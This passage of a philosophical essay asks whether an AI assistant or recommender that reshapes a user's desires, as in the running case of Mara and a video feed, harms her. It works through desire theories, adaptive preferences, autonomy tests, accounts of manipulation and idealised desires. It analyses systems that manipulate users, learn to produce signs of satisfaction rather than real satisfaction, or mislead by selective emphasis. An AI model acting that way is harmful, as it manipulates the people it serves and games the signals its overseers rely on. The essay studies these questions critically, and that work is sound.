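The privileged objective avoids the question of timing by choosing one set of desires as the standard, such as those a person would have if fully informed. The objective is sound if the designer chooses well. But the designer has to justify the choice, and the system may still change the person's actual desires to serve the privileged ones.

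### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, gives each of the person's possible selves a veto, so the system doesn't have to choose between them. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as high as doing nothing, that is, if *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every θ in Θ, where *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the expected total reward of π according to *R*<sub>θ</sub>. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

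The idea has a precedent in the debate about nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Pettigrew pointed out that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating her judgement, so he required her agreement both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues extend his test to long sequences of actions and to every self the person might become.

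ParetoUD sometimes allows influence. If Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, for example, the system may encourage either career, because the undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all regard staying undecided as the worst outcome. ParetoUD also avoids comparing one self's utilities with another's, since it only compares a policy with inaction from each self's point of view.

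With Bob, however, the criterion permits only inaction, because his natural self vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories. This is the right result for Bob, but the same rule blocks much ordinary help. If a person could come to have very different sets of desires, almost anything useful will be worse than inaction according to one of those possible sets.

The criterion gives a bad result in Mara's case. If the assistant does nothing, she spends her evenings on the feed, which scores −12 by her original desires and +8 by the reshaped ones. Helping her see her friends would raise the first score to −4 but lower the second to −10, so the criterion forbids it. Reshaping her desires would leave her evenings and both scores unchanged, so the criterion permits it.

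We can avoid the second half of this result by giving Mara's original reward function an objection to being reshaped. Then reshaping fails too, leaving only inaction. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such objections only indirectly, since its reward functions don't directly evaluate a change from one set of desires to another.

The reshaped Mara has a veto only because the assistant can create her. If neither the assistant nor anything else in the model could change Mara's desires, only her original desires would count, and helping her would easily meet the criterion. So it permits a system to do less for people the more ways the system has of changing them.

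### Whether any rule about timing could work

Carroll and colleagues give counterexamples to each of the eight proposals, and conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. This doesn't prove that no objective can succeed. A proof would have to state conditions that any acceptable objective must meet, and show that no objective meets them all. The eight also leave out some proposals, including Mariqueo-Russell's weighting by stability. The researchers acknowledge that their verdicts on the examples are their own moral judgements.

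One of their arguments applies beyond the eight. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She values being nudged at −100 while tired and at +100 once energised. Her case has the same formal structure as Bob's, but many people would say the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If both judgements are right, no rule based only on formal structure can get both cases right, however it weights earlier and later desires.

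Diana's case isn't the most convincing one to pair with Bob's. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving her on the couch as more or less acceptable, and nudging her as hard to assess. She may also have wanted to be fit all along, so that only her mood has changed. Bob's case isn't purely a change of desire either, since a conspiracy theorist differs from other people mainly in what he believes. A desire theorist could say that Bob has always wanted to know the truth, and that the system frustrates this desire at every step, whatever he says about it.

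Suppose a girl with no interest in music hates her first piano lesson, but her teacher persists and she comes to love playing for its own sake. Another girl, with no interest in slot machines, hates her first evening on a slot machine app, but the app keeps prompting her and she comes to love playing it for its own sake. The strengths and dates of their desires match exactly, and neither girl ever regrets the change. Any rule based only on strength and timing must treat the two girls alike, but most of us think the teacher benefited her pupil and the app did not benefit its user.

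Someone who accepts the reshaping assistant will say that both girls are better off, and comparing the two cases doesn't force her to change her mind. Someone who thinks the girls differ needs more information than the dates and strengths of their desires, most obviously what each girl came to want and how she came to want it. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might resolve such cases, but they doubt that designers could obtain one for every situation.

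## Excluding desires because of their kind or origin

The piano pupil and the girl with the slot machine app developed equally strong desires at the same times. If only the pupil benefited, something must disqualify the other girl's desire, which might be its kind or its history. Either answer would suit a desire theorist, who could still say that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, except that some wants, including manipulated ones, don't count.

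### Urges and attractions

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to try to get it, so whatever she freely does is what she most wanted to do. In the other sense, she wants something only if it genuinely attracts her, meaning that she finds it appealing and feels at least some enthusiasm for it. In an example Heathwood takes from Justin Gosling, a man is about to go for a walk on a fine day when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and he visits the acquaintance instead. He will say that he didn't want to make the visit at all. He was free to take the walk, so in the behavioural sense he must have wanted the visit more, but only the walk attracted him.

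Heathwood argues that only attractions matter for wellbeing. His view explains how we can sacrifice our own good. If you crave the last slice of pizza but let a friend have it, you do what you most want in the behavioural sense, so a theory that counts such wants has trouble explaining what you gave up. Heathwood's view also explains why a month of quitting cigarettes is a bad month for the smoker, even though by not smoking he gets what he most wants, in that sense, at every moment.

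Parfit's drug case fits this pattern too. His addict seems to take the drug each morning without enthusiasm, so on Heathwood's view satisfying the desire does him no good. The same goes for some of the desires that apps produce. A click shows that a user was disposed to click on a video, but the video may not have attracted her. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They too may have had only an urge, in which case satisfying it didn't make them better off.

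But a system can also produce real attraction. Heathwood accepts that if the drug does come to appeal to the addict, and has no bad effects, then Parfit has benefited him, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" biases us, because addictions ordinarily damage people's health, work or relationships and this one doesn't. He compares the case to introducing someone to a new food or hobby. He is also inclined to count desires that aren't autonomous. So he would presumably say that the app benefited the girl who came to love it, provided it did her no harm. That is a lot to assume about a slot machine, and some of our unease about her may come from picturing the lost money and sleep. But the distinction doesn't help a critic who has set those harms aside and is still uneasy.

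Even where the restriction applies, it does less than it seems to, because it excludes the desire the assistant added without restoring the ones the assistant weakened. Suppose the reshaped Mara's desire to watch the feed is only an urge. Its strength of 10 then counts for nothing, and her evenings watching the feed score −1 − 1 = −2, because she still faintly wants to write and to see her friends. This is much less than the +8 they score when the urge counts, but it is still better than the −4 she would get from evenings with her friends if the assistant had left her desires alone.

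Existing proposals for separating genuine desires from compulsions may also draw the line in the wrong place. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers several of them and finds that they fit our judgements about cases poorly.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers who worry about where desires come from have often had lost desires in mind. The political theorist Jon Elster (1983) named his book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. An unconscious process removes the fox's desire for the grapes, which relieves the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Elster contrasts this with deliberately shaping one's own desires, as someone might who trains herself to enjoy a quieter life. He used the idea to criticize utilitarianism. If we measure the fox's wellbeing by his present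 desires, keeping the grapes from him doesn't make him worse off.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People who have lived with severe deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on desire or contentment will understate how badly off they are. He cites a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, although the widows were generally more deprived. The survey covered how people judged their health rather than what they wanted, but it suggests how far standards can adjust. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to compare it with others'. Sen and Nussbaum both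 conclude that we should look at people's capabilities, or real opportunities, instead of their desires.

A desire theorist would prefer to keep desires and exclude the adaptive ones, but this defence also has to add absent desires. If we ignore the fox's distaste for grapes, he has no desire about them either way, so going without them still doesn't lower his welfare. To show that he is worse off, we have to count the desire he would have had if he could have reached them. For Mara, this means returning to her original desires, by which her evenings on the feed score −12. Adding absent desires requires a baseline. Mara at least had a life before the assistant that can serve as one, but someone born into deprivation may never have had the desires that deprivation prevented, and could have become many different people in better circumstances.

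A recommender's user also differs from the fox, who can't reach the grapes, because a recommender usually supplies more of something and leaves the alternatives open. Mara's love of the feed therefore isn't sour grapes, but her indifference to her friends might be, if they stopped inviting her because she never came and she then decided they had always been dull.

Some adaptation seems plainly good. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that a preference shaped by what is feasible can still be worth satisfying if the person would endorse it on reflection. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to her limits, and we would be glad for her. Zinke cites Bruckner to support the view that Ann, the hopeless singer, should adjust her ambitions. If Bruckner is right, we shouldn't exclude a preference just because it is adaptive. What matters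 is whether the person can endorse it, although people can also endorse preferences that result from injustice.

The philosopher Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, warns against the opposite error, in which outsiders discount what oppressed people want on the often mistaken assumption that oppression produced it. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may still want more food herself but care more about keeping his goodwill, because she has no income of her own. She is making the best of bad options, and an official who dismisses her wishes as adaptive takes away one of the few things she still controls. Khader thinks development workers should question preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, but should do so together with the people who have them. This gives them a reason to examine some preferences more closely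 than others, but the reason depends on an idea of flourishing that a desire theorist doesn't have.

Designers of AI systems could easily make the error Khader describes. Suppose a man who can rarely leave his house becomes fond of a companion chatbot. A designer might discount his fondness as an adaptation to loneliness and withdraw the product. If nobody visits him afterwards, he has lost the chatbot without getting anything in return.

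### Whether the person would accept the history

A desire theorist could also exclude desires that aren't autonomous. L. W. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, holds that a person's wellbeing consists in her satisfaction with her life, so long as that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Contentment that results from indoctrination doesn't qualify. A desire theorist could borrow the autonomy requirement and apply it to desires, though Sumner isn't a desire theorist himself. Sumner also thinks we should accept a person's own assessment unless we have evidence against it, which partly answers Khader's worry.

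This leaves the question of what makes an attitude autonomous. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed a test that looks at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if three conditions hold:

- The person didn't resist the desire's development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
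- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The test is attractive because it uses the person's own judgement and doesn't require her to have created her desires from nothing. It also explains why learning the truth about an influence can matter so much. Suppose the girl with the slot machine app learns that its makers timed the prompts for moments when she was bored or upset. If she would have resisted on learning this, her desire fails the test. If the piano pupil learns that her teacher chose easy pieces to keep her interested, she will probably be grateful, so her desire would probably pass.

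Still, the pupil hated her first lesson and may well have resisted becoming a pianist, so the test, taken literally, could disqualify her love of music. Christman later moved to a version based on whether a person would feel alienated from the desire when she reflects on its history. The pupil's love of music fares better under this version, but the other girl's desire may pass too, since she might read about the app's prompts, shrug and carry on playing.

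The more serious difficulty is that a system can change the standards Mara reflects with. Suppose an assistant persuades her, over several months and without clouding her reasoning, that comfort matters more than achievement. Looking back, she approves of how she came to love the feed. Christman could require that her new standards also pass the test, judged by her earlier ones. But those earlier standards have a history too, and tracing it back leads to values she absorbed as a small child, before she could assess anything. Either those values count without having passed the test, and we need to know why, or they don't count and nobody has autonomous desires. One could answer that autonomy comes in degrees and that it is enough for a person to be able to revise her values. That seems sensible, but it replaces a test of a desire's history with a judgement about how open-minded she is now,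 and someone who loves the feed may be fairly open-minded.

### What manipulation is

We could instead exclude the desires that manipulation produces. Engineers might train a recommender to maximise viewing time without wanting Mara to lose interest in her friends, and we can suppose that the software has no intentions of its own. Whether the recommender manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

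*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Much of what the recommender does is hidden in this sense. Mara knows that software chooses the videos, but she doesn't know what it has learned about her, including that she keeps watching when she feels left out. On their view, though, someone must intend to hide the influence, so a recommender that nobody designed to hide its influence isn't manipulating her.

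The account also seems to miss open manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines an expert in online marketing who doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why, tries to ignore them, and begins to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether someone manipulates you would then depend partly on how observant you are, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public instead of restraining companies. The general point that manipulation can be open is convincing, although not everyone will agree that the baby advertisements are manipulative, since advertisers place openly commercial messages all the time.

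Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that, for Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. This account covers guilt trips, which needn't be secret. But it requires an attempt, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) likewise describes Noggle's manipulator as influencing people intentionally. Our recommender doesn't attempt anything in that sense, so on his account it doesn't manipulate Mara.

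We could drop the attempt and ask only whether Mara's new desire is faulty, but that question is awkward for a desire theorist. If the desire is faulty because its object isn't worth wanting, some things are worth wanting independently of anyone's desires, and the desire theory is false. If it is faulty because it conflicts with her own view of what she has reason to want, the fault disappears once the system has changed that view too.

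Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) has a similar problem. He treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts akratic choices, which go against the person's better judgement, as mistakes. The slot machine app's early prompts seem to manipulate the girl in this way, since they wear her down until she plays when she thinks she shouldn't. Once she loves playing and thinks she should, she is no longer making that mistake. So the account gives grounds for condemning how her desire began, but not for objecting to the desire she has now.

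On Klenk's account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals reasons for her to do so. He first called this "carelessness" but later preferred "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the earlier word suggested someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care. His definition fits the recommender better than the others do, because the recommender shows Mara whatever keeps her watching, whether or not the videos give her any reason to watch. Klenk argues on this basis in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people.

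The definition still requires an aim, which our recommender may lack. Klenk addresses this in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, by considering all influence that isn't accidental, rather than only intentional influence. YouTube's recommender increases viewing because engineers optimised it to do that, so its influence isn't accidental, even if nobody intended its effect on a particular viewer. This seems the right way to describe such systems, and it doesn't require us to decide whether software has intentions.

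But Klenk's account is too broad to tell us which desires to exclude. On this account, parents manipulate small children when they use whatever works to get them to do things, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. The piano teacher also manipulates her pupil if she hands out stickers without caring whether they show the pupil anything about music. We would then have to ignore the pupil's love of music along with the other girl's love of slot machines.

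Klenk also points out that he has defined what it is to manipulate someone, not what it is to be manipulated, and this limits what any such account can do for a theory of wellbeing. Suppose a friend picks 50 videos for Mara because the friend thinks they are worth watching. In a second case, a recommender picks the same 50 because they will keep Mara on the app. She watches them in the same order and comes to love them equally in both cases. On Klenk's definition, only the recommender manipulates her. If manipulated desires don't count, watching the videos is good for her when her friend picks them and worthless when the app does. It is hard to believe that Mara's enjoyment benefits her in only one case, though we may think worse of the company than of the friend.

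The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives a related example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and sharpens her ability to reflect. We might say the teacher wronged her. But if she comes to love the subject, it would be strange to tell her that her love of it doesn't count.

Susser and colleagues think that online manipulation harms people economically, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that we need empirical tests to know whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A desire theorist who excludes only non-autonomous desires would need those tests too, because showing that a company used manipulative methods wouldn't show that any particular user's desires were no longer her own.

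### Wants that producers create

John Kenneth Galbraith made a version of this argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He claimed that in rich countries production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, through advertising and people's wish to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that we can't justify producing more by pointing to those wants, because people wouldn't have had them without the production. He imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came independently of production, we would be right to applaud whoever supplied the shirts. But if supplying the shirts brings the demons, we should wonder whether it is a sensible way to help him.

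Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. We learn from other people to want nearly everything apart from food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, but we don't infer that novels have no value to their readers. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence what people want. But each producer is only one influence among many, including its competitors, and none can decide what a given person will want.

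Hayek was clearly right that a desire can come from outside and still be worth satisfying. Excluding every induced desire would rule out most of culture. But his reply doesn't show that all ways of creating wants are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar defence of nudges, based on the fact that some influence on our choices is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man competing for a job to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. The comparison shows that a deliberate push can be wrong where accidental ones aren't, but not that a desire is worth less to a person because someone pushed her into it.

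Hayek's confidence also depends on his claim that no producer controls the result, and AI might undermine that claim. Good salesmen and teachers already study the people they deal with, and every advertiser is self-interested. A company that reaches a billion people has more influence than a shopkeeper, but the number of other users doesn't by itself change how Mara's desire arose. A recommender combines personalisation, self-interest and scale in a less familiar way. It can test different videos on Mara thousands of times, keep whatever works, and do the same to the friends who might have told her that she was spending too long on her phone. Hayek assumed that uncoordinated influences would leave each person room to compare them. If one system supplies much of what Mara and her friends see and hear, they have less to compare it with.

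At present, AI seems to differ from advertising in degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Phillips assembled a large body of evidence that critics of advertising greatly overestimate its power, and critics of AI could be making the same mistake. The clearest sign so far that chatbots create desires is the increased wish for companionship in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but the increase was modest and unlike the effect of Galbraith's demons. Still, Hayek's reply was partly a claim about how much producers can do, and a large enough difference in degree would defeat that part. It would not affect the other part, because on a theory that ignores the origins of desires, a taste that one very powerful company taught Mara is no more foreign to her than one she learned from her neighbours.

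### Whether a utilitarian can justify the exclusion

Zinke doubts that a utilitarian can justify a rule of this sort. She suggests one example, the Preference Principle, under which we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when that is impossible. By "actual" she means the intrinsic and idealised preferences that people already have. The principle permits a parent to steer Ann away from pop music and a couple to reconcile their honeymoon plans, but it forbids plugging people into the preference adjustment machine when we could give them what they want.

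It gives the right result for Mara, who wants to see her friends and can. But its condition about impossibility can require the kind of adaptation that Sen and Nussbaum criticized. Suppose an official has no money to build a school and no power to raise any. He can't satisfy a girl's wish for an education, so the principle requires him to make her stop wanting one. A defender could reply that the school is possible if the government pays for it. The principle would then need an account of which obstacles we may treat as fixed, and whether an obstacle is unjust seems to matter. The principle also gives the piano teacher no reason to awaken a love of music in a child whose existing preferences she could satisfy in other ways.

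Zinke herself objects that the reasons for putting existing preferences first seem to come from people's autonomy, identity or authorship of their preferences. She fears that the same is true of most variants, such as principles based on Elster's contrast between deliberate and unconscious adaptation or on Bruckner's idea of reflective endorsement.

A desire theorist could answer that autonomy belongs in the account of wellbeing. If only autonomous desires count towards a person's good, a utilitarian who maximises wellbeing will respect them without treating autonomy as a separate value. The restriction needn't be arbitrary, because it seems to come from the idea that made the theory attractive: that what is good for someone should depend on her own concerns rather than somebody else's. On this view, a desire that a company installed for its own purposes expresses the company's concerns.

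This answer makes the theory consistent, but I doubt the original motivation supports it. Railton's idea was that a person's good must engage her, and the feed engages the reshaped Mara completely. If we say that it engages someone who isn't really Mara, or isn't Mara as she made herself, we are relying on identity and authorship, as Zinke predicted. There is nothing wrong with caring about those things, but anyone who does has a reason to protect Mara's desires that doesn't depend on how much satisfaction they bring her, and has given up the simple view that wellbeing is getting what one wants.

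The best utilitarian answer treats the Preference Principle as a decision procedure justified by its results, without claiming that manipulated desires are worth less. The most obvious argument for the procedure is that reshaping is risky, since Mara becomes dependent on whoever supplies the feed. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the risk alone protects her only if the feed is more likely than not to close. If it closes, the reshaped Mara's evenings with her friends score −10. If *q* is the chance that the feed survives, reshaping her has an expected score of 8*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is greater than the −4 she gets from help whenever *q* is above one third.

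A better argument is that systems allowed to change desires will tend to learn to produce signs of satisfaction rather than satisfaction itself. Nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so developers reward systems for signs such as clicks, ratings and an absence of complaints. These are usually easier to produce than a lasting attraction that is then satisfied. A company allowed to change what its users want will therefore tend to produce users who check compulsively, feel flattered or have stopped bothering to object, and none of them need have a satisfied desire in Heathwood's sense. A rule that protects existing desires keeps complaints meaningful, because a company can't answer them by changing the people who complain. The rule will sometimes prevent a change that would have done people good, but a utilitarian can accept that if companies would abuse exceptions more often than they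 used them well.

This argument relies only on satisfaction and some plausible assumptions about incentives, so Zinke's claim is too strong if it covers rules for people and companies that make mistakes. But like the rule of asking for consent, the argument doesn't settle whether a perfectly reliable assistant would make Mara better off by giving her a lasting love of the feed.

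## Correcting desires by information and reflection

We could ask whether Mara's love of the feed would survive if she knew the facts and thought clearly about them, instead of asking where it came from. Many desire theorists define a person's wellbeing as what she would want after good reflection. On their view, even a desire that a company gave her counts if it would survive this reflection.

Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains the appeal with two examples. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes his mind when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, the information seems to have improved the desire. A designer who adopted the privileged objective in Carroll and colleagues' table could use informed desires as the standard, but would need a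 procedure for finding them.

### Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton

The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and called it cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings to mind the relevant facts available to the science of her day, as vividly as she can and at moments when they bear on what she wants, without anyone praising, blaming or rewarding her. Brandt counts any desire that would survive this process as rational. He expected the process to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs, on a few untypical experiences, on early deprivation, or on attitudes that a person absorbed from others and that her own experience would not have produced. For example, someone who craves money because he grew up poor might find the craving fading as he keeps reminding himself that he has enough.

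Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in what she does, from her true preferences, which she would have if she had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The person needn't actually reflect in this way, so an observer has to work out what her true preferences would be. Harsanyi also excluded preferences arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum, even if they are well informed. This exclusion doesn't affect Mara, since watching videos isn't malicious.

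Both procedures can count something as good for a person who would get nothing out of it. James Griffin gave the example of caviar, which he might want if he knew everything about its taste but would not benefit from as he is now. Peter Railton instead asked what an informed person would want for their uninformed self. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a comforting glass of milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him.

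As Heathwood points out, though, the adviser might find his ignorant self so pathetic that he wishes him ill. We could stipulate that the adviser cares only about his ignorant self's wellbeing, but then the account is circular, because it explains what is good for a person in terms of what someone who wants that person's good would want.

### Whether actual desires are enough

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that desire theorists don't need to correct desires by information and reflection. As with the allergic man and the cherry pie, he says that satisfying an ill-informed desire is good in itself, even when its effects make it bad overall. To test this, he imagines being thirsty beside a polluted river and compares drinking with not drinking over only the next few minutes, before any illness begins. He seems better off over that period if he drinks. Similarly,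 a man who dreads the dentist's drill should usually go anyway, but if he were certain to die just after the appointment, he would do better to skip it.

Heathwood says much the same about desires that marketing creates. His example is a late-night infomercial that makes him want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, it does him no good, because his version of the theory requires a desire to last while it is being satisfied. He may also have spent money he needed for other things. But if he can afford it and stays pleased with it, Heathwood thinks he is better off for having it. Someone might object that he doesn't "really" want the gadget. Heathwood replies that this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his others, and a theory of actual desires already counts the harm from such conflicts.

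This works well when the assistant has only half changed Mara. Suppose it has raised her desire for the feed to 10 but left her desires to write and to see her friends at 8 and 6. Her evenings on the feed score 10 − 8 − 6 = −4, while writing the novel and seeing her friends would score 8 + 6 − 10 = +4, so giving in to the feed is bad for her overall. Once the assistant has weakened the other two desires to 1 each, the feed scores 10 − 1 − 1 = +8 and the other life scores 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Her desires now barely conflict, so by Heathwood's test the more thorough assistant has not harmed her wellbeing.

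Heathwood could add that we judge lives by their excellence and dignity as well as by the person's wellbeing. He thinks the man who counts blades of grass lacks excellence but not wellbeing, and he could say the same of Mara. That may well explain some of our unease about her, but it doesn't help preference utilitarians, who hold that only wellbeing matters to what we ought to do.

The philosopher David Enoch raises a different objection to idealisation. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to improve the watch. Desire theorists say that our desires make things good for us, so Enoch asks why they want to improve those desires, unless they already have some other idea of what is good.

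Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that someone who wants a thing under a false impression doesn't quite want the thing as it is. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, none of which requires a view about which flavour should win. Idealisation likewise gives a person an accurate impression of her options and lets her form her own preferences.

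This is a good answer to Enoch, but it shows how little idealisation may do for Mara. Idealisation corrects a mismatch between a thing and her idea of it, but after months of watching she already knows exactly what an evening on the feed is like. She has never finished a novel, so if either desire rests on a false impression, it could easily be the old one.

### Whether anyone could take in every life

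Idealisation also has to make sense as a procedure. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind it as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could see every life open to her as it would seem to her from within. She argues that an adviser with this view might have no authority over us, and that no such view may exist.

Norlin (1995) sets out both arguments in a review. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would like her to.

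Someone choosing between peach and licorice ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she picks, but someone deciding whether to become sensitive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Mara's adviser has this problem because she must feel the pull of the feed as the reshaped Mara does and also miss Mara's friends as the original Mara would.

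An adviser might instead learn about the lives by living them. Sobel considered two ways of doing this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, her memories of the earlier lives distort her experience of the later ones. For example, after many kisses, she cannot find out what a different first kiss would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers her memories at the end, she may find that her judgement of the lives changed depending on which one she was living, and she needs a reason to trust one judgement over the others. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

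The same ordinary facts can also produce different desires depending on the order in which someone learns them. Suppose Mara first learns in vivid detail how many years novels take and how few find a publisher. She may be so discouraged that the pleasure of finishing one seems irrelevant to her when she hears about it. If she hears about the pleasure first, she may want it enough that the years of work seem worth it. David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt, which is that we can represent the same facts in different ways, and a film may move someone when a table of figures does not.

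Some of Loeb's objections are practical. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, reports his concern that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that a person's judgement might keep changing as she learned more. Loeb also thought that Brandt's restriction to the science of the day would make a person's good depend implausibly on when she lived.

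Defenders have several replies. Norlin says that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person herself could know, a version he thinks Rosati might accept. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell argued that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa argued that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Rosati also complains that the account ties a person to her present motives and leaves out her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting those ideals among her motives.

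The most useful of these replies is to require less information. Mara doesn't need to survey every possible life to decide how to spend her evenings, and most questions about an assistant involve only a few options. But someone has to decide which facts she doesn't need, and if the order in which she learns facts can change what she ends up wanting, the choice of facts can too.

### Unknown desires and missing facts

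These objections mix two complaints. One is that we can't find out what a person would want if fully informed, much as nobody knows the weight of a particular whale that was never caught, even though it had one. The other is that there is no fact about what the person would want, much as there may be no fact about whether a coin that nobody tossed this morning would have landed heads.

Loeb's point about the lifetimes needed shows that the theory is hard to apply, but a utilitarian can respond with a simpler decision procedure, such as asking people again after a week, or after they have spoken to someone who has tried both options. Rosati's chameleon and the effects of order raise a different problem, because there may be no fact about what a person would prefer. If Mara would prefer her friends after hearing the facts in one order and the feed after hearing them in another, and neither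 order is better, more research won't reveal which she "really" would prefer.

Still, the theory can give an answer in some cases even if it has a gap in others. A reader of Gwern's summary compares the problem to baldness, since some heads are borderline but plenty are clearly bald or clearly not. If Mara would choose her friends over the feed in every reasonable order, there is a fact about her informed preference, even if the same orders lead to different choices about the novel. Where the choices differ, a defender of the theory can reasonably call the options incomparable, but that gives no reason to stop an assistant from moving her from one to the other.

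### When the assistant supplies the facts

AI makes idealisation more necessary and, in some ways, easier. Most of the documented effects of chatbots are changes in belief, which information can in principle correct. A user who won't apologise because a flattering chatbot told her she was right may want to apologise once she hears her friend's side. If so, the theory discounts her refusal, as critics want, regardless of how she came to refuse. An assistant could also supply far more facts about someone's options than a friend could.

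Cases are harder when the system has already altered the desires from which reflection starts. Brandt's therapy begins with whatever desires the person has. If the reshaped Mara goes over the facts every day for a year, including how the assistant changed her, and still loves the feed, her desire is rational by his standard. Knowing the desire's history might weaken it, as in Christman's test, but if it doesn't, Brandt gives that history no further weight. On his view, then, the more deeply rooted a change is, the less open it is to criticism.

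The assistant may also supply the facts. Suppose Mara asks it what she would want if she were better informed. It can mislead her without lying, by describing the novel's difficulties vividly and its rewards briefly, or by mentioning her friends just after an evening that went badly. Brandt recommends vivid repetition, which good advertising campaigns also use. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments suggest that supplying a large amount of information is an effective way to change minds.

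A sensible check is to have others repeat the process. If a friend, a rival company's system and a person who gave up the feed all present the facts, in different orders, and Mara reaches the same view each time, the view probably doesn't depend on who informed her. Agreement between several chatbots would be weaker evidence if their developers trained them on similar ratings. Even with independent informants, this check can reveal a biased presentation but not the effect of desires that Mara brings to every conversation.

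### Desires about desires, and about a whole life

Some of Mara's own desires might determine which of her other desires count. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished an addict who wishes he didn't want his drug from one who is content to want it. He was explaining what makes a will free, but several philosophers have applied the idea to wellbeing, counting a desire only if the person wants to have it. In Parfit's drug case, the addict presumably doesn't want his morning craving, so on this view satisfying it does him no good.

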